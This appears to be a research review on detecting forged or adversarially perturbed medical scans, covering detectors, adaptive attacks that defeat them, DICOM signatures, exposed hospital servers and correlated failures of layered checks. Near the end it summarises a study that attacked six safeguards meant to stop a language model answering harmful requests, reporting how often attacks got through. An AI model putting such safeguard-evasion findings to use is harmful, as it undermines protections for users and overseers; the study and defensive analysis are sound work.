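A detector that learns from forgeries may come to rely on the quirks of particular generators. Grabovski and colleagues avoided this by using a diffusion model that had never seen a forgery. They trained it on about 77,000 CT slices and 47,000 MRI slices. The method has four steps:

1. The model trains as diffusion models usually do, by learning to remove random noise, but only from authentic scans.
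2. To check a suspect scan, the software cuts out the area of interest and runs one noise-removal step on it, although nobody has added any noise.
3. It compares the result *x′* with the original *x*. The score is the average squared difference over all *n* pixels: (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)².
4. It flags the scan if the score is above a threshold, which the hospital can set from the scores of authentic scans.

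The model should leave authentic tissue almost unchanged but disturb the fine patterns left by another generator. For example, if three pixels with values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49 become 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, the score is about 0.00003. If they instead become 0.47, 0.55 and 0.46, the score is 0.0009, or 27 times as high.

The table shows the AUROC for the larger of the detector's two versions. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to edit scans.

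| Scans and generator | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, Stable Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Lung CT, Stable Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Lung CT, CT-GAN | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Both generators were therefore new to the detector. It could barely detect when CT-GAN had removed a tumour, and none of the eight other methods in the comparison did much better. Grabovski and colleagues believe this is because CT-GAN adds noise that masks the removal. CT-GAN's makers could not have been trying to evade this detector, which did not exist until five years later.

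The paper's abstract reports an average AUROC of 0.96 for removed tumours, which seems to leave out the CT-GAN result. This average equals the mean of the best scores on the two Stable Diffusion sets, 0.98 and 0.94. The 0.94 came from the smaller version of the detector. Including CT-GAN lowers the mean to 0.82.

The method also needs an area of interest, which is a problem when someone has removed a tumour. A hospital could check both lungs patch by patch, but the false alarms would add up. If a scan has 200 patches and the detector wrongly flags 1% of authentic patches, independently of one another, about 87% of untouched scans (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) would raise at least one alarm.

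### Finding the edited area

Some detectors take a whole scan and learn where to look. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, describe one for CT that works as follows:

1. It cuts each slice into overlapping squares of 64 by 64 pixels and turns each square into a list of 512 numbers that describe its texture.
2. It gives each square a weight, α, according to how suspicious it looks. The weights within a slice add up to 1, and the detector uses them to average the squares into one description of the slice.
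3. It gives each slice a weight, β, in the same way, and combines the slices into a description of the scan. From this it calculates the probability that someone has edited the scan.
4. It multiplies the two weights to map the suspicious areas. A square with a weight of 0.4, in a slice with a weight of 0.5, gets 0.2.

The researchers used lung scans edited by four generators, including CT-GAN. They trained the detector on scans from each generator in turn and tested it on scans from the other three, which gave 12 combinations. The AUROC averaged 0.92 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, while the best competing method averaged 0.83. The most suspicious point on the map lay inside the edited area 70.6% of the time. The outline was less exact, with the overlap between the predicted and true areas averaging 42.4% of the total volume they covered.

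All the scans came from LIDC, so the detector could not succeed by recognising which collection a scan came from, but it could still have used a slice's position in the body as a shortcut. Giving the detector that position raised its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.92, which Pontorno and colleagues attribute to some parts of the chest being more susceptible to certain edits. But the edits probably also cluster where LIDC's patients happened to have nodules, and a real forger may edit other places. The researchers plan to test scans from other hospitals, and they report no test against an adaptive attacker.

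In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to mark a suspicious area, explain what is wrong with it and then give a verdict. They used 90,000 chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. A third were authentic, a third had an added lesion and a third had a lesion removed. Ten image editors produced the forgeries. Most, such as Nano-Banana and GPT-Image, work from written instructions. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, then rewarded it in a second round for covering the edited area, keeping to the required format and reaching the right verdict.

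The detector missed 140 of 20,000 forged test images and wrongly flagged 89 of 10,000 authentic ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model given written advice on what to look for, reached 69.2%.

When the researchers left four of the ten editors out of training, the detector's accuracy fell to 93.9%. This figure overstates how well it detects forgeries from new editors, because the test still included forgeries from the six familiar ones. The detector caught about 94.5% of all forgeries. If it still caught 99.2% of those from familiar editors, it caught only about 87% of those from new ones (0.6 × 99.2 + 0.4 × 87.4 ≈ 94.5). It also flagged 7% of authentic images, up from about 1%.

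A detector can reach the right verdict but give the wrong reasons for it. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their detector without showing it where the edits were. It was just as accurate as the full version, at 99.3%, but a language model scored its explanations at 53.9 out of 100, compared with 90.2 for the full version. A clinician should therefore not treat a detector's explanation as independent evidence of forgery. The study does not report any test against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

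### Disturbing the image to expose a perturbation

The methods above look for traces of a generator, but a perturbation may leave none. A detector can instead test whether the diagnostic model's answer is unusually fragile. In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a simple way to do this:

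1. The diagnostic model scores the image.
2. Software adds weak random noise, and the model scores the image again. The software repeats this eight times and takes the median.
3. If the score has changed by more than a threshold, the software flags the image. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in clean images.

For example, if that standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. The detector then passes a clean X-ray whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.88 but rejects a perturbed one whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.30.

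The noise is meant to break up the attacker's precisely calculated changes while leaving the anatomy recognisable. This depends on how a neural network responds to noise. The method would not work on a model that simply adds up weighted pixels, because random noise would shift the score by the same small amount whether or not someone had perturbed the image.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, with three network architectures and four standard attacks. On average, it detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Its lowest detection rate for any combination was 81.7%. The method does not learn from attacked images, but the researchers chose the noise strength that worked best in these tests.

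The tests left out attacks that had failed to change the model's answer. This is defensible, because a failed attack does little harm. In one test on chest X-rays that kept the failed attacks, the detection rate was 86.1%. A more serious limitation is that the attacks that worked in small steps stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so the attacked images were only just past the point where the answer flips, and a little noise could flip it back. The results may not hold for attacks that make the model confident in the wrong answer, like those by Finlayson and colleagues.

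### Attackers who take the defence into account

| Detector | Was the generator or attack new to it? | Result | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedForensics, Li and colleagues | No | 91.6% correct | None reported |
| The same, with retina images | Yes | 86.6% correct | None reported |
| HexMIL, Pontorno and colleagues | Yes | AUROC of 0.92 | None reported |
| MedForge, Chen and colleagues | No | 99.2% correct | None reported |
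| The same, with fewer editors in training | Four of ten | 93.9% correct | None reported |
| Added noise, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Yes | 94.8% detected, 3.0% false alarms | None reported |

Earlier defences also did well until researchers designed attacks to get past them. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences against perturbations. Two included a detector, and the other three were meant to make the diagnostic model harder to mislead. They repeated the original attacks and then ran adaptive ones, keeping the changes to each image as small as before. The table shows how accurately the defended models classified images.

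| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity inside the model | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Detector combined with adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| The same | Retinal scan | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Average of several models | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
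| Modified network layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

The AUROC of the detector in the first row fell from 0.97 to 0. It rated every perturbed image as more normal than every clean one, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Levy and colleagues had to substitute a different network in two of the defences, the average of several models and the modified layers, because the original design performed poorly on their data. Those results are less direct evidence against the published versions.

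The study covers perturbations, so it does not show how easily a forger could evade HexMIL or the MedForge detector. But those detectors are also neural networks, and their high scores come from tests against forgers who were not trying to evade them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would work against a forger who knew about them and adapted.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim far more than their evidence supports. Their conclusion lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths, but they report no attempt to craft one. They argue that noise destroys information, so a perturbation that survives it is hard to make. Yet Levy and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that researchers could make perturbations robust to interference. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also criticise a rival method for its weakness against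 adaptive attacks, and concede that their own would be less resistant to visible patches.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the gap in difficulty between detecting a perturbed image and diagnosing it correctly despite the perturbation is smaller than it may seem.

Tramèr's theorem concerns a diagnostic model that can also reject an image as suspicious. Such a model is robust at distance ε for a given scan if it diagnoses the original correctly and either rejects or correctly diagnoses each altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn this model into one that never rejects an image and correctly diagnoses every version within ε/2.

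In an example where ε is 4 brightness levels, an attacker changes each pixel by at most 2. The new model first runs the old one on the altered scan and uses its diagnosis if it gives one. If the old model rejects the scan, the new one searches all images within 2 levels of the scan at every pixel for one that the old model accepts, and uses the old model's diagnosis of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original scan is within 2 levels of the altered one and the old model accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4 levels of the original, because both are within 2 levels of the altered scan. The old model never gives a wrong diagnosis within 4 levels of the original, so its diagnosis of that image is correct.

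No computer could carry out this search for a real scan in a reasonable time, so the result is not a practical defence, but it can be used to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, in which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual limit on each pixel meets this condition, but the usual measure of a patch's size does not. The theorem also has little bearing on forged tumours, which change some pixels far more than a small ε allows.

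Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors for everyday images and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of a size that reduced the best known classifier to 30%. The theorem cannot rule out that a detector is a breakthrough, but most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

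The October 2026 detector invites the same doubt. To find the share of images on which a detector and its diagnostic model might fail, Tramèr adds three rates:

failures ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate

For one of the three networks, tested on chest X-rays against the PGD attack, the sum is 2.9% + 0.7% + 6%, or 9.6%. If those rates held against every attack of the same size, one could in principle build a classifier that correctly labels about 90% of X-rays under any perturbation half as large. The network had no special training against attacks, and PGD reversed at least 93% of the answers it targeted. A little random noise is very unlikely to make up the difference. Tramèr counts randomness among the simple defences already known to be ineffective, so the detection rate would probably fall sharply against an adaptive attacker.

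### One forged scan in 100,000

Forgeries make up half or more of the images in most of these tests, but they must be far rarer in hospitals, although nobody knows how rare. Suppose that one scan in 100,000 is forged, and that a detector catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of authentic scans. In a million scans, it would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 forgeries but also flag about 10,000 authentic scans, so only about one flagged scan in 1,000 would be forged.

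For any share of forged scans *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Raising the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every forgery, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

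Current tests are too small to show that a detector is that good. A detector that raised no false alarms on 10,000 authentic images, the number in the MedForge test, could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 3 in 10,000. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to test the detector on about 300,000 authentic scans and get no false alarms. The scans would have to come from many hospitals, because an unfamiliar scanner might also set off the detector.

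A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise between five and six false alarms a day at a hospital that handles 200,000 scans a year. If staff investigated every alarm and found nothing for months, they would probably start to dismiss alarms, including the rare real one.

The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect forgery, such as in a disputed insurance claim. If investigators think there is a 5% chance that someone forged the scan, an alarm raises it to about 83%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.3%. These figures assume that the forger did not prepare for the detector. If an adaptive forger can evade it half the time, a scan that raises no alarm still has about a 2.6% chance of being forged.

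## Signatures, hashes and comparison with other records

Checking whether a file has changed since the scanner produced it can reveal a perfect forgery, which no detector that examines only the image can do. The check catches a forged tumour or an invisible perturbation as reliably as a crude edit, because any change to the file counts. Unusual anatomy and unfamiliar scanners do not trigger it, so it avoids the main source of false alarms in manipulation detectors.

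### How a hash and a signature reveal a change

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Suppose a tiny scan has three pixels with values of 52, 57 and 61. A toy hash could multiply them by 1, 2 and 3, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 31:

1 × 52 + 2 × 57 + 3 × 61 = 349 = 11 × 31 + 8

The hash is 8. If someone brightens the middle pixel to 60, the sum becomes 355 and the hash becomes 14. This toy hash would miss many other changes because it has only 31 possible remainders. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and no publicly known method can alter a scan without changing its code.

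A hash alone is not enough, because an attacker who can replace the scan may also be able to replace the stored hash. *Data Integrity of Radiology Images Over an Insecure Network Using AES Technique* describes a similar weakness in a check that encrypts a summary image of a whole set of scans. The researchers tested the check on sets with images added, deleted or altered, and acknowledge that it reports no change if someone replaces both the whole set and the encrypted data.

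A digital signature solves this problem with two keys. Levy and colleagues explain that the scanner encrypts the hash with a private key that nobody else has, and that anyone can check the result with the matching public key. With small numbers, the method works like this:

1. The scanner's private key is 7 and its public key is 3. Both work with the number 33.
2. To sign the hash 8, the scanner computes 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2. This is the signature.
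3. The radiologist's workstation uses the public key to compute 2³ = 8, which matches the hash of the unaltered file.
4. If someone has changed the middle pixel to 60, the file's hash is 14 but the signature still gives 8, so the check fails.

To pass off the altered scan as genuine, an attacker would need a valid signature for 14. Anyone could find one by trial and error with numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

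### What DICOM supports

A DICOM signature is stored in the image file. According to *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft amendment to the standard by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, it comes with a date, a list of the data it covers and the signer's certificate, which identifies the owner of the key. Anyone can change data outside that list without invalidating the signature. For example, if a signature covered the pixels but not the patient's name, someone could attach the scan to a different patient. DICOM therefore requires that when a technician or physician signs to approve an image, the signature cover the image, the examination's identifiers and any details the signer could verify, such as those on the screen.

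Hospital systems often change a file's format when they pass it on, which can break a signature even if nobody has tampered with the image. DICOM has one profile for systems that forward all the data unchanged, so that the scanner's signature remains valid. Under another, the system validates signatures "wherever possible", removes any that its format changes may have broken, and signs the data again. When an archive re-signs a scan this way, the radiologist has to trust the archive as well as the scanner, and an intruder who controls the archive might get it to sign an altered scan.

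The standard also still allows MD5 and SHA-1, two old hashes for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same code. This weakness mainly helps someone who can prepare both files before signing, such as a clinic that submits its own images. An intruder who alters a finished scan must match a code that already exists, which is much harder. The draft amendment, last revised in March 2026, would phase out SHA-1 and replace a certificate format that most certificate issuers no longer support.

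Eichelberg and colleagues put the typical lifespan of a digital signature at a few years, but a patient's scans may remain useful for much longer. A certified timestamp, which DICOM allows but does not require, can help show that someone signed an old scan while the certificate was still valid.

### How widely hospitals use signatures and encryption

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that they had never seen an archive using signatures, although some archive suppliers offered them. Encrypted transfer stops an intruder on the network from reading or altering a scan on its way to the archive, but a supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals did not enable it because "it is not common practice". In the hospital where the researchers tested their attack, the scanner sent one copy of each scan unencrypted and another over a connection that was supposed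 to be encrypted, but the researchers could read both.

More recent surveys suggest that little has changed, at least among systems exposed to the internet. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 9,141 DICOM services online in October 2025. Only 410 (4.5%) supported TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, and about a third of those used a weak form of it. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* (Huq and Alves) counted 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025. Five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, though others may have used encryption on a different port.

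Some of these services are decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) removed likely decoys and other false results from a January 2026 scan, which cut their count by 39%. Of the 4,021 addresses left, 3,979 accepted a connection without credentials, and none of those used encryption. The researchers warned the operators, but a follow-up scan in May found only a modest improvement.

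We can't estimate from these figures how many hospitals encrypt scans internally, because a hospital that leaves its archive open to the internet is probably careless in other ways too. None of the three surveys counted signatures. The best recent evidence on signatures is a broader statement by Brüggemann and colleagues that healthcare facilities do not use DICOM's security features, which include signatures, and that software often lacks them. This is consistent with Mirsky and colleagues' finding, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

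One obstacle to using signatures is managing the keys. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed the limited use of signatures to the lack of a widespread system for confirming whose key is whose. Certificates also expire, and Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired one can cut the connection between medical devices and endanger patients. A hospital may reasonably worry more about losing those connections than about a forgery nobody has yet seen.

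Researchers disagree about how practical signatures are. Levy and colleagues recommend them over machine-learning defences because a hospital's imaging network is closed and handles each scan from creation to analysis. Finlayson and colleagues expected checks at every stage to be extremely costly, because images pass through many hands and healthcare has no shared system for verifying them. Levy and colleagues' argument is stronger for a scan that stays in one hospital than for a photograph that a private clinic sends to an insurer.

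### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the data it covers have not changed since someone with the private key signed them, but not that the data were true then. The table covers the case in which the scanner or camera signs each image and the recipient checks the signature.

| What the attacker does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Adds a tumour to the stored scan | Fails |
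| Adds a tumour and deletes the signature | Nothing to check |
| Substitutes another patient's signed scan | Passes, but the signed name is wrong |
| Alters the image inside the scanner before it signs | Passes |
| Photographs someone else's skin | Passes |
| Alters the image on the radiologist's screen after the check | Passes |

An attacker can easily bypass the check by deleting the signature if the hospital accepts unsigned scans, as almost all hospitals must while most devices do not sign them. If a scanner saves each slice as a separate signed file, an attacker can also delete a slice unnoticed because the remaining signatures stay valid. To detect this, the hospital also needs a signed list of the slices.

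A signature can expose only changes made between signing and verification. Mirsky and colleagues placed their interception device between the scanner's workstation and the archive, so a signature from the workstation would have exposed any change made there, but not a change by malicious software on the workstation. Levy and colleagues advise verifying the signature on the radiologist's workstation, or in the diagnostic software, just before anyone uses the image.

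A dishonest authorised user is harder to stop. A technician can scan the wrong person and give the scan a valid signature. A dermatologist who perturbs photographs on the clinic's computer would invalidate a signature made inside the camera, but not one that the clinic adds after the change. An insurer would therefore need cameras whose keys the clinic cannot use to sign other files. Even then, the signature would be valid if an eye doctor put a computed pattern on the lens before taking the photograph.

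### Watermarks and scans that resist editing

A watermark is a hidden signal in the image itself. In a simple version, software sets the last binary digit of each pixel to match a secret pattern, which changes each pixel by at most one level. A forger who repaints 4,096 pixels without knowing the pattern would get about half of their last digits wrong, and the errors would show where the edit was, whereas a signature shows only that something has changed.

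Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device or product that used watermarks, possibly because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. With a reversible watermark, software can restore the original pixels after the check, but every viewer then needs that software.

Another approach changes the scan so that forgery software leaves visible damage. *MITS-GAN* (Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator to add a protective pattern to each slice of a lung CT. During training, a discriminator pushed the protected slice to look like the original, while a second objective rewarded the generator when CT-GAN badly distorted the slice. In the edited squares, structural similarity to the original was 0.74, compared with 0.87 for an earlier protection method. The paper gives no figure for an edited scan without protection, so it is unclear how much of the difference from the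 original came from adding or removing a tumour.

The cost in image quality may be considerable. Pasqualino and colleagues describe the pattern as imperceptible, and the protected scans had a structural similarity of 0.98 to the originals. But their signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 decibels implies a typical change of about 4% of the maximum pixel value:

10^(−27.9/20) ≈ 0.04

On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 10 levels, or twice the limit Finlayson and colleagues set for their attacks. The paper also reports a typical error of 51, without a unit, in the squares chosen for editing. If these are Hounsfield units, the standard measure of density on CT, the error is about as large as the difference between water and muscle. The paper did not test whether radiologists or diagnostic models could still find disease in the protected scans, so the method could conceivably hide small or faint nodules.

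It is also unclear how well the protection would work against other forgers. The researchers trained the generator against a fixed copy of CT-GAN and tested the protection only against that software. A forger could use a different image generator or train one on protected scans. The researchers suggest applying the protection in the background after the scan, which would leave the scan unprotected until then. Changing the scan would also invalidate any signature the scanner had already made, so the hospital would have to sign it again.

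### Matching the image to the patient

Comparing an image with other records can reveal a false scan even if nobody signed the original. Finlayson and colleagues propose comparing a suspected swap with the patient's earlier images and searching everything an insurer has received for images that seem to show the same person under another name.

An ordinary hash would find only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the hash. The search therefore has to compare what the images show, which makes false matches possible. If software wrongly matches one pair of images in a million, a search through 5 million images would produce about five false matches for every new image. Comparing the new image with a few earlier ones from the same patient avoids most of these false matches, but only works if the patient has earlier images.

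Neither check would expose a perturbation or most forged tumours, because the image still shows the right patient. CT-GAN repaints only about 0.003% of a large scan, so ribs, blood vessels and airways still match. A wholly generated X-ray would be easier to catch, unless the forger started from one of the patient's own images.

Finlayson and colleagues argued for these checks but did not test them. If the matching software is a neural network, an attacker might also be able to perturb a swapped image so that it appears to match the patient. Levy and colleagues' success against other defences makes this plausible, but the attacker would have to fool both the matching software and the diagnostic model.

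### Testing the finding again

Testing the patient again can show whether the disease is real. This works best against an added tumour, because doctors usually order another scan or a tissue sample before treating one. The radiologists and the model tested by Mirsky and colleagues rarely missed a real cancer, so if a large tumour is missing from a repeat scan a few days later, the first scan was probably false or belonged to someone else. By then the patient may already have suffered, and a politician given a false diagnosis may have withdrawn from an election.

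Hidden disease is harder to detect, because a normal-looking scan gives doctors little reason to order another test. An earlier scan that shows the tumour would expose the removal, but if the patient has no earlier scan, persistent symptoms or an abnormal blood result may be the only warning.

The most useful test depends on what the attacker changed. A perturbation affects one file, so a second photograph of the same mole, taken by someone else, should restore the model's usual answer. For a forged tumour, a different type of scan or a tissue sample provides new evidence, while a second opinion on the same file does not. A normal blood test may be only weak evidence that the tumour is forged, since many cancers leave blood results normal.

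The new evidence must also be out of the attacker's reach. An intruder who stays in the network could alter the repeat scan too, so a scan at another hospital is a better test. Laboratory results may be no safer than images. Hospitals commonly send them using HL7, a standard for exchanging medical records, and Brüggemann and colleagues found 917 HL7 services exposed to the internet. None showed signs of using HL7's own login feature, and only 14 appeared to check the sender or recipient. The researchers did not try to change any data, but they assume almost all the services would have allowed it. More than half of the machines running these services also offered a DICOM service, so an intruder on one of those machines might be able to alter both a scan and the laboratory result that should contradict it.

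## Combining several checks

A hospital can run several downstream checks on the same scan, so an attacker has to get past all of them. If the checks miss attacks independently, the chance that an attack passes them all is the product of their miss rates. Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But checks often miss the same attacks, a problem known as correlated failure, and an attacker who knows about the checks can look for a forgery that passes every one.

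### How correlation changes the miss rate

For two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that pass both:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The correlation *r* is 0 if the misses are independent and rises as they coincide more often. If each check misses 20% of attacks, the product is 4% and the square root is 16%, so 4% of attacks get past both checks if *r* is 0, and 12% if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 0.5, the second check misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first (12 out of 20), even though it misses only 20% when tested alone.

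Differences in the quality of forgeries are enough to make checks fail together. Suppose a third of forgeries are so good that each check misses 60% of them, while every check catches all the rest. Each check then misses 20% of all forgeries. Even if the checks fail independently on the good forgeries, two checks both miss 36% of those, or 12% of the total. Adding a third check of the same kind lowers the figure to 7.2%, which is nine times the 0.8% expected if the checks failed independently across all forgeries.

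A low correlation *r* can be misleading when one check is much better than the other. If one misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 40%, at most 5% of attacks can pass both, and *r* is only about 0.28 at that limit. The weaker check then catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Counting the attacks that pass both checks is safer than relying on the correlation.

### Independently written programs that failed together

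Software engineers have faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system follows the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

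Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99.0% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130.

The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were hard, and several people got them wrong in the same way.

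Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it is less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Hospitals would have a milder version of this problem. To be reasonably sure that a set of checks misses fewer than 1 forgery in 1,000, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 forgeries and have none pass. The test forgeries would also have to be as good as a real attacker's.

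Some recent work still assumes that checks fail independently. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a computer network with three layers of defence. One layer detected 61.6% of attacks and all three together detected 95.2%. The paper lists the independence assumption among its limitations, because an attacker who defeats one layer may be well placed to defeat another. The first two layers in the simulation together miss 10.6% of attacks, but they would miss about 21% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

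*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) simulates hospital networks and has a similar weakness. In the simulation, prevention lowers the chance of a break-in, and containment separately lowers the chance that it spreads. A more capable attacker does better against both. But the researchers chose all the numbers themselves, so the simulation can't show how often both defences fail together in a real hospital.

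### Attackers who target all the checks at once

Even an accurate measure of the correlation between two checks describes only the average attack, and an adaptive attacker can choose a better one. Suppose an attacker can make many versions of the same forged tumour and test them on copies of both checks. If the checks are independent and each version has a 4% chance of passing both, independently of the other versions, 57 versions give a 90% chance that at least one passes. If the checks are correlated and the chance is 12%, about 18 versions are enough. Using independent checks therefore roughly triples the number of versions the attacker needs, but doesn't stop the attack.

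He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They combined three detectors of perturbed images, developed by different teams, and flagged an image if any of the detectors did. An attacker who knew all three could still mislead the image classifier without being flagged. The attacker had to change the image about 60% more than without the detectors, but the change was still too small to see.

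Part of the reason was that perturbations designed to evade one detector also evaded a second detector 18% to 96% of the time. One of the three detectors missed at least 92% of the perturbations designed to evade the other two, so adding it to either of them would have helped very little.

He et al. also attacked a combination of two methods that seemed complementary. One removes small changes spread over many pixels, and the other removes large changes to a few. The attack succeeded on every image, which is a reason not to assume that two checks fail independently just because they work differently.

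Later defences have had similar trouble. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network, with the image supplied at several resolutions. Under a standard attack, its accuracy was 62% on one collection of everyday images and 48% on another. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 11% and 14%.

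These figures are corrected. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the paper's first version accidentally let the attack exceed its limit on pixel changes. Fort, who helped design the defence, reports that a stronger version of it kept more than 20% accuracy on the second collection in a preliminary test, which is better but still weak.

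In the most relevant medical study, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) attacked diagnostic models for eye disease, pneumonia and brain haemorrhage. Detectors monitored each model's internal activity for signs of manipulation. Ordinary perturbations are easy to detect because they push this activity far outside its normal range. Yao and colleagues designed their attack to also keep the activity close to that of authentic images with the diagnosis the attacker wanted.

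The table shows the share of perturbed images that each detector caught, before and after this addition, at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images. The basic attack was PGD, and no pixel could change by more than 1 level out of 256.

| What the detector uses | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training images | 98.6% → 13.2% | 100% → 50.5% | 100% → 23.1% |
| Distance from typical activity | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
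| Spacing between similar images | 98.6% → 35.5% | 100% → 1.5% | 100% → 23.1% |
| A simple trained classifier | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 51.5% |
| A neural network | 100% → 8.2% | 100% → 0% | Not reported |
| Uncertainty of the diagnosis | 9.1% → 0% | 22.7% → 0% | 100% → 1.5% |

The improved attack still changed the diagnosis in at least 90.9% of cases. Running all six detectors together would hardly have helped. On chest X-rays, they would have caught at most 52% of the perturbed images (50.5% + 1.5%) and, if their false alarms were independent, flagged 47% of the clean ones.

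The attackers had full access to the diagnostic model but did not know which detector was in use. They didn't need to know, because all six detectors relied on the same internal activity. A detector that examined the image separately might have done better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests, first separately and then as a complete set. The best single safeguard let through 65% of the attacks aimed at it. The researchers calculated from the separate tests that all six together should let through 47%, but an attack on the complete set succeeded 57% of the time. The calculation already allowed for safeguards failing on the same requests, so the overlap in failures seen in the separate tests can't explain the gap.

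One explanation is that some safeguards alter the input to later ones. This could also happen in a hospital, if software that removes noise from a scan also removes the traces that a manipulation detector relies on. Chance may also contribute, because a request had to get through in six separate attacks to count as a success in the calculation, while the attack on the complete set had to work only once.

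Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that much of the correlation between safeguards came from the requests themselves. Some harmful answers were easier to obtain than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the average correlation, excluding pairs with the strongest safeguard, which blocked almost everything. As in the example of good and crude forgeries, checks can miss the same cases even when their designs differ.

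Combining different kinds of model can make an attacker's task harder. In *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection software, attacks designed for models that respond smoothly to small changes did not reliably work against models built from decision trees, or vice versa. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows mathematically how a majority vote can become much more reliable as models are added, if their failures are sufficiently independent.

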